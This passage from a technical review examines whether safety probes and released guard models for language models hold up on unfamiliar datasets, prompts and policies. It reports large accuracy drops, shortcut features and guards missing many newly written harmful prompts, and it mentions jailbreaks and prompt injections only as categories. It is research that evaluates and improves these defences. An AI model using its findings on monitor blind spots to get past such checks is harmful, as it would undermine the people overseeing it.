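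(1 + 1 + ½) / 3 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

The same limit applies to a classifier that sees only the photographs. A probe that read both on Qwen3-VL reached 0.98.

Partial-input checks also work on text. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) studied datasets whose labels are supposed to describe a model's response, not the prompt. All responses to a prompt stayed on the same side of the split. Even so, a classifier given only the prompt predicted the labels well on full datasets, presumably because some kinds of prompt mostly draw unsafe responses. Its performance fell to near chance when the test used matched prompts, each with both a safe and an unsafe response. Keeping all responses to a prompt on one side of the split therefore doesn't stop a classifier from judging the response by the prompt.

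Matching reduced a BeaverTails sample from 30,120 responses to 11,597 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset, from 159,478 to 23,212. But it can reveal that a detector doesn't work. Kadadekar tested a published method that scores a response by its similarity to the average safe response. On the matched PKU-SafeRLHF data, this score had an AUROC between 0.457 and 0.501, depending on the embedding model. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.595.

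Hiding the responses would be a useful check on the benchmarks that Jeon and colleagues held out. Those benchmarks label the prompts, and nobody relabelled the 42,899 responses. A refusal of a harmful prompt therefore counts as harmful, and a classifier could in principle get a perfect score without reading any responses. Some of the 42% of harmful rows that their classifier missed may be refusals that it was right not to flag.

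### When a row belongs to two groups

Grouping MSSBench rows by request gives different groups from grouping them by photograph. Text prompts have the same problem when a jailbreak surrounds the request. If a user puts two unrelated 60-character requests after the same 900-character jailbreak, the two prompts share 896 of their 1,016 shingles. That is a similarity of 0.88, so the near-duplicate method would group them. Either request alone would have a similarity of only 0.06 to its jailbroken version, so the method would separate the request from that version. Near-duplicate clustering therefore tends to group prompts by jailbreak, while Jeon and colleagues group them by request.

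If a dataset combines each of 100 requests with each of ten jailbreaks, merging rows that share either a request or a jailbreak links every row, directly or through other rows, into one group, which leaves nothing to split. In their four-way test, Zhang and colleagues merged cases that shared a photograph, which left 278 groups. Each case also had two requests to describe the picture, drawn from a list of only eight wordings. Merging cases that shared a wording would almost certainly have joined them all, so the eight wordings appear on both sides of the split, and the team notes that the results may partly depend on them. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise draw the student's pressure phrases from fixed lists, so a phrase can appear in both the development and test sets.

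A researcher can hold out requests and jailbreaks together by discarding the rows that pair a training request with a test jailbreak, or the reverse. If 20% of the requests and 20% of the jailbreaks are for testing, then 64% of the rows are used for training, 4% are used for testing, and 32% are discarded. Running one split by request and another by jailbreak wastes less data and shows which kind of novelty lowers the classifier's performance more, but neither split tests a new request inside a new jailbreak.

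### Nearest neighbours and the dialect audit

Another check for leaks is to find the most similar training row for every test row and read the closest pairs. This search should use a different similarity measure from the one used to build the grouping key. If a researcher uses shingle overlap for both, the search will find almost nothing, even if the training and test sets contain many paraphrases of each other's rows.

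Checking the finished split can also catch programming mistakes. An early version of Zhang and colleagues' code put many rows in the wrong part of the split, which reversed their conclusion about which detector was better. They found the bug by writing a second, independent version and comparing the two.

Kim and colleagues grouped their prompts by identifier and then checked the split by text. They needed the identifiers because versions of the same prompt can have very different text. One standard English prompt starts with "Little girl seated at dining table" and its Jamaican version with "Likkle gyal siddung a dining table", and these openings have a shingle similarity of only 0.18. The team found no shared base prompts or identical texts across the split. They also compared the standard English prompts by their 5-grams, or runs of five consecutive units of text. The highest Jaccard similarity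 between a training prompt and a test prompt was 0.68, for a single pair.

This is good evidence that little wording leaked, although two base prompts could still describe the same scene in different words. The check covers only the grouped split, so it can't show how much a random split would have leaked.

The filter's accuracy on the held-out prompts was nearly 100% when the training data had equal numbers of prompts from all six varieties of English. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that safe and unsafe concepts are easy to separate, but as with other one-sided sources, the filter could have learned to tell the two apart by their style. All 2,400 safe base prompts are photo captions that GPT-5.4 expanded with phrases such as "35mm lens" and "golden hour", while all 2,216 unsafe ones come from a separate benchmark of risky prompts.

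## How far scores fall when a whole dataset is held out

A classifier that has learned the style of its training datasets should do worse on a dataset from a different source. Fomin measured this drop using probes that detect malicious prompts. A probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from datasets in the training data, and 0.912 when they came from datasets left out of training. The share of unsafe-safe pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

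The benchmark combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The safe ones include office emails and everyday instructions. Fomin merged two datasets built around the same password, which left 17 datasets to hold out one at a time. He also repeated the test on three other language models.

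| Language model | AUROC, five-fold cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The last gap should be about 16.9 based on the scores beside it, but this small discrepancy doesn't affect the pattern. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, scored 0.910 with datasets held out, no better than the 8B version.

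Six of the datasets have official test sets, and the Llama-3.1-8B probe's AUROC on these was 0.997. An official test set can therefore inflate scores as much as a random split does when its prompts come from the same source as the training data. The next table compares the probe's accuracy on each official test set with its accuracy when it had trained on none of that dataset.

| Dataset | Content | Official test set | Dataset held out | Gap (points) |
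|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | jailbreaks, injections and safe prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | password extraction only | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | jailbreaks, role-play and safe prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | safe emails only | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | injections and safe prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | context manipulation and safe prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

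The two accuracy columns cover different rows. The deepset test set has only 116 rows, so accuracy on it is uncertain by about seven points either way.

Across all 17 datasets, the probe did best on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, where it correctly passed 99.6% of prompts. It also caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in tool outputs. It did worst on HarmBench, where it caught only 42.8% of harmful requests. AdvBench also consists of direct harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of them, so the type of attack doesn't predict the result well. Results also depended on the language model, and a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

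Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the score of 0.912, but this treats the 105,034 rows as independent. An operator who wants to predict the probe's accuracy on a new dataset has a sample of only 17 datasets. The probe's average accuracy across those datasets is 80.6%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the 95% interval for the average is roughly plus or minus eight points.

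### What the probes may have learned

Because most of these datasets are one-sided, a classifier that recognised every source and always gave that source's more common label would be right on about 90% of the benchmark. The activations contain the information needed to identify the source. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and its accuracy was 89.1% with the raw activations that the main probe used. Accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each one represents a single concept. Guessing uniformly among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

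Source recognition can't fully explain the probe's 94.5% accuracy on jayavibhav's official test set, because half of jayavibhav's prompts are malicious and identifying the source alone would give 50%. The probe must also have learned to tell jayavibhav's malicious prompts from its safe ones, and much of what it learned was not available from the other 16 datasets.

To find the features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin compares each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when one dataset is missing. The retention of feature j is

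r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

where w_j is the weight with every dataset in training and w_j^(−i) is the weight without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, 1.9 without Dolly and 0.06 without jayavibhav, with the other values in between. Its retention is 0.06/2.0 = 0.03. One real feature had a retention of 3%, and jayavibhav was the dataset it depended on.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 for Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the count would be 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 with a cutoff of 0.7.

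Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious, either. Six of the 14 shortcuts depend on mosscap, which supplies nearly all of the benchmark's password-extraction attacks. Even a feature that detected these attacks well could lose most of its weight when mosscap is held out, because the only password examples left in training would be the 114 from the other password dataset.

Removing all 14 features barely changed the average AUROC on held-out datasets with both labels, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. The score rose 2.8 points on deepset and fell 2.4 on jayavibhav. Fomin thinks other features with much the same information make up for the removed ones, and so doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

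### Copies between datasets and within them

Duplicates are another possible cause. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts were exact copies of prompts in another dataset. All of the copies were safe prompts shared between datasets that contain only safe prompts.

These duplicates can't explain the gap and probably make it look smaller. If a prompt is in both Dolly and another safe dataset, holding out Dolly leaves the other copy in training, where it helps the probe classify the Dolly copy as safe. Fomin also expects that removing the duplicates would widen the gap.

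The audit doesn't count near-duplicates within a dataset, which a random split would scatter across the folds. It reports that prompts from the same dataset are more alike than prompts from different ones (an average text similarity of 0.635 against 0.545), but the higher average could come from a common topic or from hundreds of rewordings of a few requests.

These datasets probably contain a lot of repetition. Every mosscap row includes the same system prompt with the same password, and BIPIA's rows come from software that inserts attack instructions into emails, tables and code. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes an extreme case in another attack collection, a released set of jailbreaks that all make the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string of text added at the end. To test a detector on more than one request, the team had to build a new version with 850 different requests.

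The 25-point drop on jayavibhav could therefore come partly from losing sibling prompts from the same scenarios and partly from losing the dataset's style, topics and labelling rules. Fomin's two protocols can't show how much each contributes, but a scenario split within each dataset would. If accuracy on jayavibhav fell from 94.5% to 90% under a scenario split, most of the drop would come from the change of source, while if it fell to 72%, most would come from repeated scenarios. Liu directly measures the overlap between training and test data for prompt-injection detectors.

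### Can pooling the scores lower AUROC?

The 0.912 comes from sorting the scores of 17 separately trained probes into a single ranking. This can lower AUROC even if every probe ranks its own dataset perfectly.

Suppose one probe scores two safe prompts 0.1 and 0.2 and two unsafe prompts 0.3 and 0.4. A second probe scores its safe prompts 0.6 and 0.7 and its unsafe prompts 0.8 and 0.9. Each probe has an AUROC of 1 on its own prompts. In the combined ranking, the first probe's unsafe prompts score below the second probe's safe ones. Only 12 of the 16 unsafe-safe pairs are then in the right order, so AUROC falls to 0.75.

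In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz give a real text-classification example in which two of four folds had scores on shifted scales, and the AUROC of the merged scores was only 0.80. They recommend computing AUROC for each fold and averaging, unless the researcher wants to penalise inconsistent scales. But AUROC needs examples of both labels, and only six of Fomin's 17 datasets have both. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) calls pooling "very risky" but notes that averaged estimates vary a lot when datasets are small.

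Pooling can also bias scores in one direction. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) point out that removing an unsafe item from the training data leaves a slightly smaller share of unsafe items. Many models' predictions drift towards the average training label, so they score the held-out unsafe item slightly too low. Removing a safe item has the opposite effect. On random data, where a fair AUROC is 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Correcting the imbalance raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81 on 49 public datasets, but added at most about two points in four analyses of medical data.

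Holding out a whole dataset changes the training mix far more than holding out one example. Based on the dataset sizes, malicious prompts make up about 41% of the training data when mosscap is held out and 52% when Dolly is. Fomin gives the two labels equal total weight in training, which should remove most of this bias, but the 17 probes may still score on different scales because each is trained on a different collection of datasets.

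Pooling appears to explain part of the 8.4-point gap, but not all of it. On the six datasets with both labels, within-dataset AUROC ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for safeguard. Each of these figures comes from one probe, so pooling can't explain the poor BIPIA result. For the sparse-autoencoder version, the average within-dataset AUROC was 0.867 and the pooled AUROC was 0.838. This three-point difference is only a rough guide to how much pooling lowers AUROC, because the two figures cover different datasets and the probes had slightly different settings.

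Accuracy on a single dataset involves no pooling, but it depends on the threshold. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA but by less than one point on jayavibhav, so a poorly chosen threshold is unlikely to explain the 25-point drop on jayavibhav.

Pooling also gives large datasets more influence, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out in its advice on grouped data. That makes little difference here, since the probe's accuracy is 81.8% when all rows are weighted equally and 80.6% when all datasets are.

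### Datasets with only one label

One-sided datasets could also distort the average. A probe whose threshold is too high can look bad when tested only on attacks and good when tested only on safe prompts. Fomin therefore recalculated the gap using only the five datasets with a reasonable number of both kinds of prompt, although one of them had only about 9% safe prompts. Accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the dataset was held out than under cross-validation, and the gap for individual datasets ranged from 3.4 to 22.2 points.

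This is strong evidence that the drop doesn't depend on one-sided test sets. The 8.4 points are points of AUROC, so this result isn't directly comparable with them. However, Fomin argues that the overall figure understates the problem because the probe does so well on several safe datasets under either method.

The sixth mixed dataset is BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. Fomin reports that including it raises the gap to 41.1 points, but that figure doesn't fit the rest of the results. With datasets held out, the main probe was right on about 74% of the rows in these six datasets, so its accuracy can't have been more than 26 points higher under cross-validation.

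Datasets with only safe or only unsafe prompts may still explain part of the drop, because they remain in the training data when a mixed dataset is held out. A probe trained mostly on such datasets can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from, which won't help it separate safe from unsafe prompts in a new dataset. Testing this would require training only on mixed datasets.

### Seven attempted remedies

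If probes rely too much on which dataset an example came from, a training method that discourages this should help them on new datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found little benefit from such methods on images, and Fomin later found little on malicious prompts. The table shows how each method changed the overall leave-one-dataset-out score. The first six results are for Llama-3.1-8B and the last is for Gemma-3-27B.

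| Remedy | What it does | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Inverse-frequency weighting | Gives rows from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Category weighting | Balances the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Inverse-square-root weighting | Gives rows from small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
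| Class balancing | Balances safe and unsafe rows, overall or within each dataset | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Domain-adversarial training | Penalises the model if a second classifier can name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Shortcut removal | Sets Gemma's 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The worst-performing remedy was deleting the directions that identify the dataset. Those directions must also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious, because deleting 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points on average. Deleting the dataset directions raised accuracy by 21 points on LLMail, a set of attack emails, but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Fomin tuned these methods only moderately and doesn't rule out better settings.

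*Prompted to Discriminate*, a later paper by Elad David and Fomin, did somewhat better by changing the input. It adds a short instruction after the user's message, asking the language model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and reads the activations at the end of that instruction. With datasets held out, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, which had the least room to improve. Asking the model to sort the message into meaningless classes called A and B worked almost as well, raising the average by 3.6 points on Llama and 2.7 on Gemma.

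The benefit was larger at a strict threshold, where the meaning of the classes did matter. On Llama, average detection at 1% false positives rose from 31% to 51% with the malicious-or-benign instruction but fell to about 23% when the instruction called the classes A and B. The probe that caught only 31% had an average AUROC of about 0.90.

### Holding out a whole kind of attack

When one dataset is held out, a similar one often remains in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, so a probe tested on either has trained on the other. When Fomin also held out whole categories, overall AUROC fell by a further 2.8 points, and accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

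The other categories changed much less. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point for jailbreaks, 0.7 for injections hidden in other text and 3.7 for safe prompts. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also left out of training. More data from the same category therefore doesn't always help, perhaps because datasets in one category can differ as much from each other as from the rest of the benchmark. For example, the probe's accuracy was 98.9% on InjecAgent and 63.1% on BIPIA, although both contain attacks hidden in outside text.

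### Results from other research teams

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found much larger drops with a narrower training set. They trained probes on one safe dataset, Alpaca, and one unsafe dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on three datasets not used in training. The table gives the range of accuracies across seven language models.

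| Unsafe training data | New rows, same sources | Dolly (safe) | HarmBench (unsafe) | AdvBench (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Each label came from a single source in training, so a probe could separate the labels by recognizing the source alone. More varied training data seems to help a lot. On Llama-3.1-8B, these probes detected 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the training data, while Fomin's probe on the same model detected 91% after training on 16 datasets. Poorly placed thresholds could also explain part of the failure, since each new dataset has only one label and the table gives accuracy, not AUROC.

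When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether each test prompt was harmful, the models were right on at least 96.5% of HarmBench and 99.2% of AdvBench. So neither difficult prompts nor disagreement over labels can explain the probes' near-zero detection rates. The probes failed to detect harmfulness that the models could identify when asked.

Wang and colleagues then looked for what the probes had learned instead. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on familiar sources, which shows that the original test didn't require understanding harm. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each unsafe prompt but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as unsafe. When GPT-4o reworded these prompts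 in a different style, the error rate fell to between 0% and 17%.

The team concludes that the probes rely on instruction-like phrasing and trigger words. But the test may have included harmless rewrites of questions the probes had trained on, which would make it unfair to them. MaliciousInstruct has only 100 questions, so a test on a held-out fifth would use 20 and could give only multiples of 5%. The reported scores include 11%, 17% and 32%, which suggests that the team tested on rewrites of the whole set. A probe that had memorised a training question as unsafe would tend to flag the harmless rewrite too, just as memorising photographs pushed scores below chance on MOSSBench.

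Some evidence avoids both this problem and the need to choose a threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes trained on XSTest, which includes safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Across four models, the probes' AUROC averaged about 0.90 on XSTest and 0.74 on OR-Bench, a similar dataset by other authors. A text-only classifier fell less, from 0.73 to 0.64. The probes still did better on OR-Bench, but their lead shrank from about 0.17 to 0.10.

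The size of the drop also depends on how the held-out data differs from the training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained to detect one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly when a model lied to please the user or when the prompt told it to be dishonest.

Not every study found a collapse in scores. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes trained on WildGuardMix, a broad collection of safe and harmful prompts, transferred "relatively well" to three new datasets. The paper attributes their low precision mainly to differences in how the datasets define "harmful", so some of the false alarms may have been correct under the definition the probes had learned.

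## How released guard models do on unfamiliar prompts and policies

Fomin and the other researchers in the last section trained their own probes, so they could choose which datasets to leave out. An operator who downloads a finished guard can't do this, and often can't learn what data its developer used. The operator can only test it on something new, such as newly written prompts or a policy different from the one used in training. Guards often score much lower on such tests, but unfamiliarity is only one of several possible reasons.

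### A 57-point drop on 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten released guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts (91.0%) but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suspects that some guards have overfitted to public benchmarks or trained on the benchmark prompts themselves, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it.

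With 145 prompts, the 95% margin of error for Qwen3Guard's score on the new set is

1.96 × √(0.338 × 0.662 / 145) ≈ 0.077

or about eight points. Its drop is therefore somewhere between 49 and 65 points. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the same calculation gives a drop of 6.5 points plus or minus 8.6, so it may not have dropped at all. These margins treat the prompts as independent. The new ones come from nine categories, with about 16 prompts each on average, and a correlation of only 0.1 between errors in the same category would widen Qwen3Guard's margin to about 12 points.

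A 57-point drop is too large to be chance, but the mix of safe and harmful prompts explains much of the drop for some other guards. Safe prompts make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that labeled every prompt safe would therefore drop almost 32 points, from 38.5% on the public prompts to 6.9% on the new ones.

Young also gives each guard's accuracy on all the harmful prompts and on all the safe ones, so we can calculate how many harmful prompts it caught in each set. The last two columns below show the results for nine of the guards, as ranges that allow for any accuracy on the ten new safe prompts.

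| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
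| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |

Llama-Guard-3-8B's accuracy was 26 points higher on the public set almost entirely because that set has more safe prompts. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Even after accounting for this difference in safe prompts, Qwen3Guard's accuracy dropped by more than 50 points, and the other guards that did well on the public prompts also had large drops.

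Young recommends judging guards by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts, but a guard that does badly on familiar prompts has little accuracy to lose. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B is an example. It blocked about half of all the harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, so more than a third apparently got no usable verdict. In 11% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

Some of the labels are also questionable. The prompts that a guard was supposed to refuse include a customer's request for a late refund after a death in the family and a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. Many policies would allow both, and a guard that follows such a policy is marked wrong. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the labels, but the guards' developers may have used different rules.

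Qwen3Guard's score also depends on whether its third label, "controversial", counts as safe or unsafe. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran the 4B version on 79,331 prompts. It caught 84% of the unsafe ones when "controversial" counted as unsafe, and 47% when it counted as safe. Young doesn't specify which rule he used. If he counted "controversial" as safe, and the new prompts received that label more often than the public ones, part of the 57-point gap would come from the scoring rule.

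Even with perfect labels, this comparison would not isolate the effect of memorisation, because the new prompts are also less direct than the public ones. The public harmful prompts are mostly explicit requests and widely shared jailbreaks, while Young acknowledges that he may have favoured styles he expected to get past the guards. A guard that had never seen a benchmark prompt would probably do worse on the new prompts too. To isolate memorisation, a researcher would need new prompts that match the old ones in style and difficulty, as GSM1k's problems matched those of GSM8K.

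Results from other models can help to rule out prompt difficulty as the reason for a guard's low score. Harsh and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-4B caught all 103 prompts they took from HarmBench but only 55% of the 154 from StrongREJECT, another public set of harmful requests. The StrongREJECT prompts can't be especially hard to recognise, because four other guards caught every one of them. Whatever the reason for Qwen3Guard's misses, a high score on one public benchmark didn't guarantee a high score on a similar one.

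### Comparing guards with the models behind them

In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by pairing five guards with general-purpose models that came from the same families but had no special training as guards. Each model received a written policy and a prompt and had to decide whether the prompt was safe under that policy.

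The familiar test was Aegis 2.0, whose categories (such as violence and self-harm) resemble those that most guards train on. The unfamiliar test was FinancialRisk, which has 2,333 prompts and a policy written for financial firms. Its eight categories include financial misconduct and the disclosure of confidential information. The table gives F1 scores for the safe/unsafe classification.

| Guard | Guard, Aegis | Guard, financial | Base model, Aegis | Base model, financial |
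|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Llama-Guard-3-8B lost 12 points on the financial policy, while its base model lost only 2. The other 10 points probably come from the training that turned a general model into a guard, because if the financial prompts were just harder to judge, the base model should have lost about as much. The two models are the same size, had much the same pretraining, and were given the same tests. Google's ShieldGemma guards lost 19 and 14 points, while their base models lost 1 and 4.

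Comparing against the base model also controls for the mix of safe and unsafe prompts. One model in the study flagged almost everything, and its precision implies that at most 58% of the Aegis prompts and 39% of the financial ones are unsafe. If Llama-Guard-3-8B had the same error rates on both sets, this difference alone would lower its F1 from 0.77 to about 0.75, and it would affect the base model in a similar way.

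The comparison doesn't control for the threshold. On the financial prompts, almost all of ShieldGemma-2B's flags were right, but it caught only 48% of the violations. A lower threshold might have caught many of the others. Liu and colleagues report no AUROC, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from a cautious threshold and how much from applying the new policy poorly. An operator who kept the default threshold would miss those violations either way.

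Granite-Guardian-8B, the main exception, shows that training a model as a guard doesn't have to make it much worse under a new policy. It lost only 2 points on the financial policy, although its base model gained 3. IBM designed it to detect an unusually wide range of risks, which may have helped. But Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, a later guard from the same family, caught far fewer of Young's new harmful prompts than of the public ones, so doing well under a new policy may not carry over to new kinds of prompt.

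Llama-Guard-3-1B did slightly better than its base model on the financial prompts, but the base model did poorly. The base model flagged 98% of the unsafe prompts with a precision of 0.38, which is close to what it would get by flagging every prompt.

### What fine-tuning on one policy does

Released guards differ from their base models in training data, method and prompt format. To isolate the effect of training on one policy, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two small general models on Aegis's 24,096 training prompts, each paired with the same 12-category policy. The models had to decide whether each prompt was safe and, if not, give the codes of the categories it violated. The table also shows results for their own method, Augmented Policy Training.

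| Model | Training | Safe or unsafe, Aegis | Safe or unsafe, financial | Naming the category, Aegis | Naming the category, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | none | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | none | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
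| Gemma-2-2B | ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

Ordinary fine-tuning brought both models to an F1 of 0.87 on Aegis. On the financial policy, the Llama model improved from 0.54 to 0.71, but the Gemma model fell from 0.81 to 0.75. Their starting points probably explain the difference. The Llama model had been flagging nearly everything, so any training that taught it to pass safe prompts was likely to help. The Gemma model could already apply the financial policy fairly well, so its score had more room to fall.

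Both models became almost unable to name the violated category, with an F1 of 0.02 or less. They had probably memorised the category codes instead of using the policy. In Aegis, criminal planning is always S3. In Do-Not-Answer, a third benchmark with its own list of categories, illegal activity is also S3, and the fine-tuned Llama model had an F1 of 0.76 for it and no more than 0.04 for any of the other 11 categories. Hate speech is in both lists, but it is S8 in Aegis and S7 in Do-Not-Answer, and the model's F1 for it was zero.

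A test on held-out Aegis prompts couldn't show this, whether the researcher split them by row or by scenario. The codes are the same throughout the dataset, so a model that memorises them can do as well as one that reads the policy.

### Augmented Policy Training, step by step

Augmented Policy Training makes one altered copy of every training example, using one of two methods to change the policy while leaving the prompt as it is.

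Category deletion removes one to five categories at random and renumbers the rest. If a prompt is unsafe, at least one of the categories it violates must stay, so it remains unsafe but its code may change. For example, a question about drug use falls under controlled substances, S5 in the original policy. If the categories for sexual content and illegal weapons are removed, controlled substances becomes S3, and a model that has memorised "S5" gets the answer wrong.

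Guideline editing applies to safe prompts. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looks for a rule that the prompt could plausibly break, then tightens an existing category or writes a new one, so the label changes to unsafe. One training prompt, a question about whether it would be fine for humans to eat any animal, is safe under the original policy but unsafe under a new category on the ethical treatment of animals. If Claude classifies a prompt as harmless under any reasonable policy, the label stays safe and the example goes through category deletion instead.

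Deletion produced 16,344 of the altered copies and editing produced 7,752. The team then trained on all 48,192 examples, originals and copies together. The question about eating animals now appears twice, with opposite labels, so a model has to read the policy as well as the prompt to label both correctly.

The method raised the Llama model's F1 on the financial policy to 0.83, higher than Llama-Guard-3-8B's 0.65, without lowering its score on Aegis. Doubling the data with plain duplicates lowered F1 from 0.71 to 0.67, so the larger dataset doesn't explain the gain. Deletion alone gave an F1 of 0.77, while editing alone gave 0.67 because the model caught every violation but half of its flags were false alarms. Editing only changes labels from safe to unsafe, so using it alone probably teaches a model to flag too much.

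The gains were smaller for Gemma. Its F1 on the financial policy was 0.81 before training, 0.75 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.80 after Augmented Policy Training. On Do-Not-Answer, where every prompt is unsafe, it caught 74% before training, 64% after ordinary fine-tuning and 57% after Augmented Policy Training. Naming the category also remained difficult, with a best F1 of 0.39 on the financial policy, against 0.53 for Llama-Guard-3-8B.

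The financial policy wasn't completely new to the team either. During development, they used 800 prompts chosen at random from the same dataset as validation data. The models never trained on these prompts, but development choices that improved results on them would tend to improve results on the 2,333 test prompts too.

Two other benchmarks avoid this problem but contain only unsafe prompts, so they can't measure false alarms. On medical prompts, the Llama model caught 99% after Augmented Policy Training, compared with 95% before any training. On prompts based on government regulations and company policies, it caught 77%, more than the 60% after ordinary fine-tuning but less than the 90% it caught when it was flagging nearly everything. All the experiments used English prompts and models with one or two billion parameters. The method might help larger models less if they can already follow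 a new policy.

### New formats and invented policies

A familiar harm can also appear in an unfamiliar format. Pham and colleagues tested released guards on ATBench, which contains logs of AI agents using tools, and on two benchmarks that supply their own rules. PolicyGuardBench pairs agent logs with written policies, and DynaBench pairs conversations with rules that a user might define. The table shows some of the F1 scores, out of 100.

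| Model | Built for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | prompts and responses | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | prompts and responses | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentDoG-4B | agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | policy violations by agents | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | general use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

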